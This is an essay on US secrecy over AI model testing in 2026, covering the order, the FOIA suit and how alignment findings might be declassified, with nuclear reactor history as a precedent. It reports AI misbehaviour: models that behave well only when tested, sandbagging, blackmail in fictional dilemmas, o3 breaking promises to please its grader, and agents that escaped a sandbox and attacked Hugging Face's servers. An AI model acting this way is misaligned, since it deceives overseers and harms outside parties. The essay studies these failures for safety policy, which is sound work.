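*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the June 2 order behind the government's 30-day reviews of new models. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for the reviews.

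The benchmarking process measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a company can ask whether its model is covered and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else.

One clause allows results to leave the agencies, which are to develop the process while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define researchers or make clear who decides what is appropriate. In a letter to the White House that month, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, took this to be the NSA director's decision. That may be how it works in practice, but the sentence about the director covers only the "determination", which most naturally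 means the threshold.

The clause probably helps outside researchers very little. An official would still have to declassify an assessment or prepare an unclassified version, and the order requires neither. A researcher whom the agencies refuse also cannot sue under the order, because it creates no enforceable rights.

Section 3 also does not deal with alignment. A cyber benchmark can show whether a model can break into a computer, but not whether it would do so against instructions. If a commercial model behaved well only during safety tests, as in the imagined program, section 3 would not direct anyone to look for the failure, classify it or warn other developers. Testers might still come across it while measuring hacking skill. If the evidence were in the transcripts of a classified test, the finding could become classified too, even though it was not about hacking.

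### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. The story relied on unnamed sources, and Gizmodo summarized it in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Concern was growing at the time that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, a statement that did not explain the pause.

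The center was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government, so the instruction cut outside researchers off from the results without reducing the government's testing work.

Budd addressed his June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. He accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help later researchers, and noted that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would leave room to redact some reports and withhold others.

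Congress asked more questions in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research. The pause, meant to allow time to put the order into effect, had lasted five months, three of them after the order's deadline. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that political staff might soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

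### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The White House also did not make the voluntary framework public. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was finished. The official said that such documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went over it with invited companies. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models, which people cannot download, and did not clearly define the national security risks that would bring a model under review. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, and that even the companies involved were essentially working from memory.

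On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over government power, asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It sued on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group requested the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, and said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

The complaint also argued that secrecy slows safety work, citing a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reconstruction from about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Outside researchers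 had detailed accounts within about six weeks, but they still could not tell whether the government's review tested for the same failure or whether the fixes they were designing would conflict with federal requirements.

This is good evidence that quick disclosure is possible after a serious failure, but weaker evidence that the framework's text would have helped researchers much, since a document about access and confidentiality might contain no technical findings.

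The government soon produced 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows screenshots of page after page of gray redactions. Readers could learn little more than that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Also in September, the two sides reached an agreement, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record. Despite that agreement, the administration declined to produce the key documents at the end of October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

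The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account on a small news site, lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One was the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another was a draft executive order, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6.

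The government cited three FOIA exemptions for the framework, which cover national security secrets, information that another statute protects (here a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information), and internal deliberations or legal advice. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but in August an official had referred to the framework as unclassified. Part of the text may have been classified all along, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only one document at a time and with a senior official in charge.

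### Classified information and information merely withheld

In 2026, the government kept some AI information secret by classifying it and some by not releasing it. Whether information is classified determines who can release it and what happens to an employee who releases it without permission.

| Material | Formal status | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models | Classified under the June order | A general description in the order |
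| The voluntary framework | Spoken of as unclassified in August; withheld in October partly as a national security secret | Accounts from unnamed sources |
| The center's evaluation reports since June | No announced decision to classify them | Reports published before the pause |
| Names of trusted partners | Withheld on national security, statutory and commercial grounds | No official list |

Only an official with the right authority can declassify a report. If a report is unclassified but withheld, the center's leaders could publish it immediately, and a new administration could easily reverse the policy. An employee who published it against instructions would not be disclosing classified information, but could still be fired. If the report contained a company's confidential business information, the employee might also be committing a crime, because a separate federal law forbids officials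 to disclose it.

FOIA is more useful when an agency withholds findings without classifying them, because the agency must then rely on another exemption. But the October refusal cited two grounds besides classification, so the government could still defend the redactions even if a judge decided that officials had never properly classified the framework.

For the imagined program, declassifying the report on the model that games its tests might not be enough to get it published. An official could agree that the warning contained no secrets and remove the marking, but still not release the report. If the model came from a company, the agency could also refuse a request for the report on commercial grounds. Someone would have to decide to publish it, and officials at CAISI's level apparently lost that power in June without their work being classified.

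### The arguments for and against secrecy

The White House has not explained in much detail why it has kept the framework private. It did not respond when Semafor asked, and Fortune could not determine whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside advice. This account of the government's case therefore relies on its court filing and on reports of what officials feared.

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing details of the tests could do harm. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers or helps with a biological weapon could teach attackers to do the same. Publishing the benchmark would let developers train for it, or keep a model's measured skill just below the threshold. Foreign governments could also learn from a public score which American model was most worth stealing. Even the DeepSeek evaluation had a drawback, since it gave a Chinese company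 a free and careful account of its model's weaknesses.

Secrecy may also make companies more willing to cooperate. The framework is voluntary, and a company might not hand over its unreleased model if it expects the government to publish an embarrassing result. The government says the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also be useful to anyone planning to steal the model.

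Critics mostly object to the secrecy of the rules, not of the test questions. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right signed a letter calling for the framework's release. The September 9 letter to the president, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and one other group, began by praising the administration's efforts (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, told Semafor that the process looked like a "de facto licensing regime". Some in the industry also expected secrecy to reduce cooperation, because companies that had not seen the rules might not take part.

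Favoritism is another worry. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing but argues that an administration that has punished AI companies before should not choose in secret who gets early access. Outside checks also matter more when the testers are understaffed. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, noted that CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the classified tests, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

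The government's argument seems strong for benchmark tasks and methods of attack. It is much weaker for results like those CAISI published on DeepSeek models in September 2025. The models were already public, so an attacker could measure how easily they followed planted instructions, and the businesses using them needed the results more than an attacker did. The argument is weaker still for alignment findings. The fear that a model will help terrorists does not justify hiding the discovery that it cheats when it detects no monitoring, unless the account also explains how to make the model do something dangerous.

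### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the UK government's science and technology department, also tests companies' models before release and has continued to publish findings on model misbehavior in 2026. Some of its research is close to the imagined program's problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), its researchers and their collaborators studied models that deliberately do badly on tests. One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team could not reliably work out which ones. A little further training on correct answers brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Any developer can read about both the method and this weakness.

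In its 2024 description of its approach to evaluations, the institute said it would publish only some of its results and would withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It also keeps some details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. In May 2024 it published results for five leading models without naming them. Other developers could learn that the safeguards on current models were easy to defeat, but customers could not tell which product to avoid.

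Like the American center, the British institute depends on companies giving it access voluntarily, yet it publishes findings. This is evidence against the claim that companies will cooperate only if the government publishes nothing, although the institute has other advantages, including a budget about eight times the American center's. Its publishing also shows little about how Britain would treat findings from its own secret program, because the institute mostly studies models that companies built and intend to sell.

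## Separating alignment findings from capability secrets

To release an alignment paper from a secret program, an official would have to work out which parts of it could help a rival build stronger AI. Most findings have up to five parts. In the imagined program's report on the model that games its safety tests, they would be:

- the failure, which is that the model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them;
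- the test that exposed it, such as giving the model the same task with and without signs of supervision;
- the fix, if the staff have one;
- the evidence from the model, including transcripts, scores and measurements of its internal activity;
- the scale and training details, such as the model's size, its data, and the computing power behind it.

A rival would usually learn the least from the failure a paper reports and the most from details about the model's scale and training. The cause of a failure can be both an alignment finding and a capability secret, as the training step is in the imagined program. A secrecy officer, who checks documents against the classification guide, also can't approve a paper one part at a time, because officials may classify a collection of facts even if each is harmless alone.

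Two papers from 2026 are good test cases for what a government would remove from alignment research in addition to commercial secrets. AI companies wrote or co-wrote both papers about failures in their own models, and had presumably removed those secrets already.

### Blackmail in Claude models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced a failure it had reported the year before, in which models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, a model reads in company emails that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The team scored models on this scenario and on two others that tempted them to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

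The team first tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but the misbehavior rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about rules and honesty, and deleted the instruction before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, apparently because the answers now included reasons. Training on almost three times as much text lowered it to about 1%.

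Another dataset consists of conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. Training on three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of staged temptations. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit, where training on the temptations had not helped. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

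It seems safe to release the finding that models that had learned good behavior almost entirely from chat did not carry it over to tasks in which they used tools. Without this detail, another developer would know only that some model had blackmailed someone in a test, and would have no reason to look for the same gap in its own safety training. That is a reason to release it even if a strict officer objects that it describes the company's training data.

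This test, like any published test, becomes less reliable because later models may be trained on text about the scenarios and recognize them. The experiments used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

A secrecy officer would probably cut most from the description of the fix. Anthropic published several of its prompts word for word, along with a procedure for producing large amounts of varied training text. A model lists types of document, divides each into subtypes, then drafts and revises documents for every subtype. Kutasov and colleagues describe the procedure as very adaptable, and a rival could presumably use it to teach a model chemistry. They also found that documents teach a model new facts better than conversations do, which would interest anyone training a model. The officer could remove both and still release the central advice, which is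 to train on reasons as well as actions and to have a model improve the answers before training on them.

A rival would learn little from the evidence, which is mostly percentages and a few transcripts about invented situations. The paper names the models and gives the amounts of alignment data, but it already omits the models' size and the computing power used to train them. If the token counts were also secret, officials could publish just the ratio between them. Readers can use the finding that one dataset was 28 times as efficient as another without knowing the size of either.

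Another developer could probably act on a paper cut down in this way, but checking it would be harder. Outside researchers can't retrain Claude, so they would have to try the method on another model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that undocumented details may matter and that other companies' models may respond differently. If the outside researchers' attempt failed, nobody could tell whether the finding was wrong or the missing details were essential, and each further cut would make such a failure harder to interpret.

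### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A model may behave well because it is pursuing what its developers want, or because it expects good behavior to earn a high score. As long as the scoring rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which reason applies. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that can separate the two. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details.

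The test changes what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. (A "belief" here is information that the model acts on.) The team generated thousands of fake news articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader wants honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The team trained one copy of the model on each set and calculated

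$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model shows some behavior $f$. $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ in the documents, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers the opposite. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader against the developer.

The documents have to say that the parties' preferences conflict, because in early trials, when the team described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read about an invented European law on coding style and concluded that the leadership must support it.

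The team applied the test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a run that included no safety training. They began with harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities changed much less.

They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

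Højmark and colleagues checked the test on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained versions of it to please the user, the grader or the leadership, and the test mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. However, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one coding habit, its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

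A secrecy officer could release this paper's description of the failure and most of the test. Every large developer trains models with rewards, so the warning applies widely and gives no rival an advantage. The published instructions for the test would have to be nearly complete, because the team needed a lot of trial and error to make it reliable. The team cautions that if the test found nothing in a new model, the setup might be at fault. The paper proposes no fix that would need to be withheld, only that developers audit models throughout training.

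The transcripts would cause more trouble. In one, the late snapshot reasons that its answers usually count as correct if it sends the right closing message and the tests pass. This describes how the developer grades the model, whether or not it is accurate. In the same transcript, the snapshot cites the invented documents from memory as if they were real, so an officer could not easily tell leaked facts from planted ones. Cutting the transcripts and keeping the percentages would be safest.

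OpenAI has already left out most of the scale details. The snapshots are labeled only "early" and "late", with no figure for the computing power used between them. Readers therefore learn that the tendency grew during training but can't estimate when it might appear in their own models. They can repeat the experiments on open models, but they can't verify the most alarming result, the growth in o3, because OpenAI has not released the snapshots. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of growth comes from a single training run.

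A classified program could partly separate an alignment finding from its capability secrets by trying to reproduce the failure in an open model and publishing that result instead of its own transcripts. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did something similar when they rebuilt a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to hide an objective, then released the copy and its data so that others could test detection methods. A reproduction would show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in the classified system. The attempt might also fail, since some failures may appear only in models more capable or more heavily trained than any open one.

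Anthropic trained a model on invented documents as part of a fix, while OpenAI and Apollo used the same technique as part of a test. A classification guide that made fixes secret and left tests open would therefore make the same technique secret in one case and open in the other.

### How far safety and capability overlap

The five-part split assumes that an officer can recognize capability information, but some safety methods also improve capabilities. In 2022 OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback. People compared a model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to give the kind they preferred. People prefer answers that are honest and harmless, but also correct and responsive to instructions, so the same training made the models both better behaved and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues,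 2025) gives this method as an example of "capability externalities", which are performance gains that accompany an improvement in safety.

Safety tests can overlap with capability too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as that score. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. They found 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday morality, 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates conversations. The ability tests correlated with one another at only about 0.68 on average. But the correlation was −0.67 for a test of whether models avoid telling users what they want to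 hear, so more capable models tended to flatter users more.

Ren and colleagues worried that companies would present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Their figures also matter for secrecy, because a published safety score can reveal how capable a secret model is. Squaring the correlation between models' safety and capability rankings gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, which is about 68% for ETHICS and 45% for flattery. Although the flattery correlation is negative, an officer who released a poor flattery score as a harmless admission of weakness would still give a rival a fairly good hint about the model's ability.

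Newer studies suggest that safety scores overlap heavily with capability when they test what a model can recognize, and much less when they test what it does. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran several agent-safety benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy at spotting unsafe behavior in records of other agents had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios correlated negatively with general knowledge, at −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous behavior, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general ability and safety, so such a score would account for about 1% of the variation in ability. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 14 models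 did a shopping task almost equally well but differed nearly threefold in how well they identified the task the user wanted.

All these studies compare finished models, so they show what a rival might learn from a score, but not whether copying a fix would make the rival's model stronger. Most of the evidence suggests the model would become slightly less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several studies of a "safety tax", in which safety training made models worse at general tasks. In one, the training that improved safety the most also reduced ability the most. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which added invented documents about AI behavior to a model's early training, much as Anthropic did later, reports only a marginal effect on general ability.

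A rival that copied Anthropic's advice dataset probably wouldn't get a more capable model, but it might get one it was more willing to use. A secrecy officer can't tell from the paper whether that would be bad.

### Which safety topics rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. They also asked which topics rival governments could work on together, and judged each by four risks. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the home country, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

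They did not give a full ranking, but put four topics into two groups. They judged two to be easier:

- Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into its training. It mostly confirms what the parties have already told each other, although inspectors in a data center might learn about its security.
- Protocols are agreed practices, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it. Writing them down seldom requires anyone to reveal something new, though countries may try to turn the standards to their own advantage.

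The other two were harder:

- Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, which a partner could use to build more powerful models or could tamper with.
- Evaluations can involve techniques for getting a model's best performance. The instruction to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some models.

Bucknall and colleagues did not rate alignment training, so their judgment doesn't cover the fix in either of the 2026 papers. Their reasoning suggests dividing tests further, because a test of hacking skill lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress, while a test of whether a model keeps a promise usually doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that rivals start with evaluations of things like bias and false statements.

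Publishing also differs from working together because readers of a paper get no access to the program's computers, which mostly removes the danger of tampering. But the government can't choose the readers and gets nothing definite in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a bargain in which the leader in a technology shares discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In their model, both sides can have reason to keep such a pact without anyone enforcing it. A leader that had already published its findings would have less to offer.

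### Whether shared safety knowledge encourages risk

Another objection to release is that safer methods may tempt developers to go faster. This objection starts from an assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) that countries racing to build a dangerous technology must trade safety against performance. If a new safety method makes speed less dangerous, a country might give up some or all of the added safety to go faster.

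An invented calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose a developer picks a speed $s$, and its accident risk is $as$, where $a$ is the danger per unit of speed. The benefit of speed is $V g(s)$ and an accident would cost the developer $L$, so it chooses the speed that maximizes

$$V g(s) - L a s$$

If every doubling of speed brings the same extra benefit, then $g(s) = \ln s$. The best speed is $V/(La)$, and the risk at that speed is $V/L$, which does not depend on the danger $a$. A fix that halves $a$ leads the developer to go twice as fast, so accidents are exactly as likely as before.

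If the benefit of speed falls off more slowly, as with $g(s) = \sqrt{s}$, the chosen risk is $V^2/(4L^2a)$, and a fix that halves the danger doubles the risk. If the developer is already going as fast as its chips allow, it can't speed up much, and the fix cuts the risk by up to half. The developer also speeds up in response to the fix only if it believes the fix works. $L$ counts only the developer's own loss, so if most of the harm would fall on other people, the developer accepts more risk than they would want, with or without the fix.

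So the objection depends on how much a little extra speed is worth. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Developers would also be most likely to use safety gains to move faster in such a race. These results come from mathematical models of states rather than observations of AI companies, and they show that the effect is possible but don't establish that it is large.

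In their model, countries that learn how capable their rivals are may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each country knows only its own, except when even a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. A paper that accidentally revealed the program's progress could therefore hurt the country that published it and still make a disaster less likely.

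The following invented example shows how much extra risk would cancel the benefit of sharing. Two developers have accident risks of 10% and 20%, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.20) = 0.28$$

The first developer then shares a fix that lowers the second's risk to 10%.

| Situation | First developer's risk | Second developer's risk | Chance of at least one accident |
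|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Sharing, and neither changes its behavior | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Sharing, and both take more risk | 15.1% | 15.1% | 28% |
| Sharing, and only the second takes more risk | 10% | 20% | 28% |

Sharing prevents about a third of the danger. It would still leave some benefit unless both developers responded by raising their risk by about half, from 10% to 15.1%, or one of them doubled its risk. That is a lot of extra risk to take because of one fix, though it is possible in a close race.

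Sharing has a worse result if the second developer would otherwise have waited. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned to limit its dangers. In its model, the country that is behind waits until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if that country is not very capable. Suppose the second developer in the example thought a 20% risk was too high and was not going to release its system. The total risk would then be the first developer's 10%. If the fix persuades the second developer to go ahead, sharing raises the total to 19%.

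The assumption that accidents are independent is also doubtful once both developers use the same fix. If a hidden flaw in the fix caused every accident, both systems would fail together. The chance of at least one accident would be only 10%, but the chance of both failing would also be 10%, compared with 1% if accidents were independent. This is a reason to let outside researchers check a fix before everyone adopts it, especially if a government releases the fix without an explanation.

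The objection is much stronger against sharing fixes than against sharing warnings, because developers learn from a fix that they are safer than they were, and from a warning that they are in more danger than they thought. Suppose the second developer would accept a 10% risk and believes it is running one because its model passes every safety test, but the real risk is 20%. If it learns of the failure and slows down until its risk really is 10%, the chance of at least one accident falls from 28% to 19%, without anyone sharing a fix. It might not slow down if it doubts the warning or fears that its rival will keep going. But the company in the imagined case underestimates its risk in the same way, and it first needs the warning, which is the part of the finding that reveals least about the secret program.

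## How reactor safety knowledge was declassified

Between 1945 and 1959, the US government declassified nearly everything it knew about civilian nuclear reactors, including how they could fail. Much of this knowledge came from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and had been secret from the start. This declassification is probably the best precedent for releasing alignment research, because it covered a whole subject rather than a few papers. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the nuclear program in 1947, withheld one unclassified accident study for about eight years. The public also learned little until 1988 about accidents at some of the reactors that made bomb material.

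### The first declassification guides

In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, asked seven scientists what it could publish. According to an early account in Physics Today, he chose reputable scientists who had played an important role in the project. Richard Tolman, one of his scientific advisers, led the committee, whose members included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. They finished their first report in about two weeks.

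Quist's *Security Classification of Information* reproduces the Tolman Committee's reasoning. The committee thought there were probably good reasons for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years, but that secrecy would disastrously weaken the country over about twenty years. It listed eight reasons to release a piece of information. Six were that release would advance some branch of science or technology, and the other two were that people outside the project already knew the information or could easily work it out. The reasons to withhold it were harm to military security, to the US position in international talks, or to the government's patents.

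The criteria for releasing papers did not include preventing accidents. A reviewer could still release a paper on reactor hazards because it advanced technology, but the criteria did not require the reviewer to consider who might be hurt if the paper stayed secret. The closest thing to a safety group was a subcommittee on biology and medicine.

The committee then sorted the project's topics into those to declassify immediately, those whose release would serve the nation's welfare and long-term security, and those to keep secret, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a page from the Energy Department's technical information office (OSTI). President Truman approved the policy, and the first declassification guide appeared in March 1946. The guide was itself classified. Reviewers saw only the parts they needed, because the full list gave an overall picture of the project.

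At first the Army read the guide literally and blocked anything it did not specifically call unclassified. Several scientists objected that the guide was meant to leave details to expert reviewers, and they soon got their way. Under the literal reading, a newly discovered hazard could have stayed secret because nobody had thought of it when the guide was written, as happens to the failure in the imagined AI program.

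Reviewers had declassified only about 500 documents by the end of 1946. From 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) let laboratory directors release papers without formal review in fields where secrets were unlikely. More than half of the technical papers from AEC laboratories came out this way in 1949.

In 1950, the AEC's test for releasing information that was neither basic science nor weapons work was whether release would help the American program more than a potential enemy's. The test is reasonable for production methods but works badly for safety warnings, because an account of a reactor accident might help both programs equally, and the test does not consider the people who live near the reactors.

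The AEC also used secrecy to protect itself. Quist reports that in 1947 and 1948 its officials refused to declassify documents about wartime radiation experiments on people. Their reasons included public relations, lawsuits and "administrative embarrassment".

### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

In June 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), the committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a plausible accident that was worse. If they could, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. Teller explained that other industries had learned by trial and error, but an error with a reactor could endanger a whole city, so the trials had to be on paper. Some of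 his friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The first engineer on the committee thought safeguards should come from experience and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

The committee also had a rule for keeping reactors away from the public:

$$R = 0.01\sqrt{P}$$

Here $R$ is the radius in miles of an exclusion area around the reactor, and $P$ is the reactor's thermal power (the heat it produces) in kilowatts. Mazuzan and Walker write that the committee had developed the rule by 1948, though it is often associated with a 1950 report. Early government reactors had no containment buildings, so the committee assumed that half of the radioactive fission products would drift away in a cloud. It allowed for weather and evacuation, and set the boundary where a person would receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill.

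For a 500-megawatt reactor, the square root of the power in kilowatts (500,000) is about 707, so the radius is about 7.1 miles and the excluded circle covers nearly 160 square miles. Doubling the power doubles the area. A plant generating 1,000 megawatts of electricity would need a radius of about 17 miles.

Even this simple safety rule could reveal a capability secret, because the amount of plutonium a reactor can make depends largely on its power. Solved for power, the rule becomes $P = (100R)^2$, so a reactor that just met it with a 10-mile radius would have a power of about 1,000 megawatts. A foreign government that knew the rule and could find the boundary on a map could calculate only an upper limit on the reactor's power, since the AEC might have closed off more land than it needed to.

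It is unclear exactly when outsiders could first read the 1950 report or the rule. Some reactor safety material was public by March 1952, when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) declassified the design of a low-cost research reactor. The design report, which the AEC sold for 45 cents, included an appendix on protection from radiation. It was written the previous spring specifically so that the government could release it. In February 1956 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, told a congressional committee that isolating reactors would probably give way to enclosing them safely, or at least be combined with it. The AEC adopted its own siting rule in 1962. An announcement now held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the AEC's public guides, which required companies to calculate an exclusion area for each proposed reactor.

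By then the old formula mattered much less. General Electric had enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell, and nearly all later American power reactors also had containment structures. This let companies build them closer to towns than the formula would have allowed.

### Opening reactor data to industry

Most of the release followed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which required the AEC to encourage a private nuclear industry. President Eisenhower wanted to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and American companies wanted to build power stations and needed the government's data to do so. Electricity companies wanted their reactors near cities because transmission lines are expensive, so they also needed safety data to show that an accident there would not poison the population.

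Members of Congress wanted more openness for another reason. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the public would trust nuclear power only if it could see how the AEC licensed reactors. The AEC feared delays, but insurers and nuclear companies backed Anderson. The AEC accepted his changes in 1957 to get the Price-Anderson Act passed, which arranged compensation for accidents and capped the industry's liability.

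Companies got the technical data in two stages. From the mid-1950s they could obtain access permits, under which their staff could read Confidential reactor information. The staff needed only a new "L" clearance, for which the government checked its existing records instead of carrying out a full investigation. Many useful reports were Secret, however, so AEC reviewers went through them in bulk and either declassified them or lowered them to Confidential. Quist gives the results of the two main reviews:

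| Review | Secret documents examined | Declassified | Lowered to Confidential | Left Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1955 to February 1956 | 30,773 | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| From February 1957 | 18,677 | 49% | 28% | 23% |

Just 35 scientists and engineers did the first review. The AEC also had about 11,000 documents reviewed for a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955. The United States could present much of its technical information there because it had agreed with Britain and Canada the previous October on what to declassify. The three countries had worked together during the war and tried to apply the same rules to the secrets they shared.

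Some of the new information came from experiments that deliberately caused accidents. In July 1954, scientists from Argonne National Laboratory destroyed BORAX-I, a small reactor in Idaho, by forcing a sudden surge of power. They published the results the next year, so designers elsewhere could learn how such a reactor behaved as it failed.

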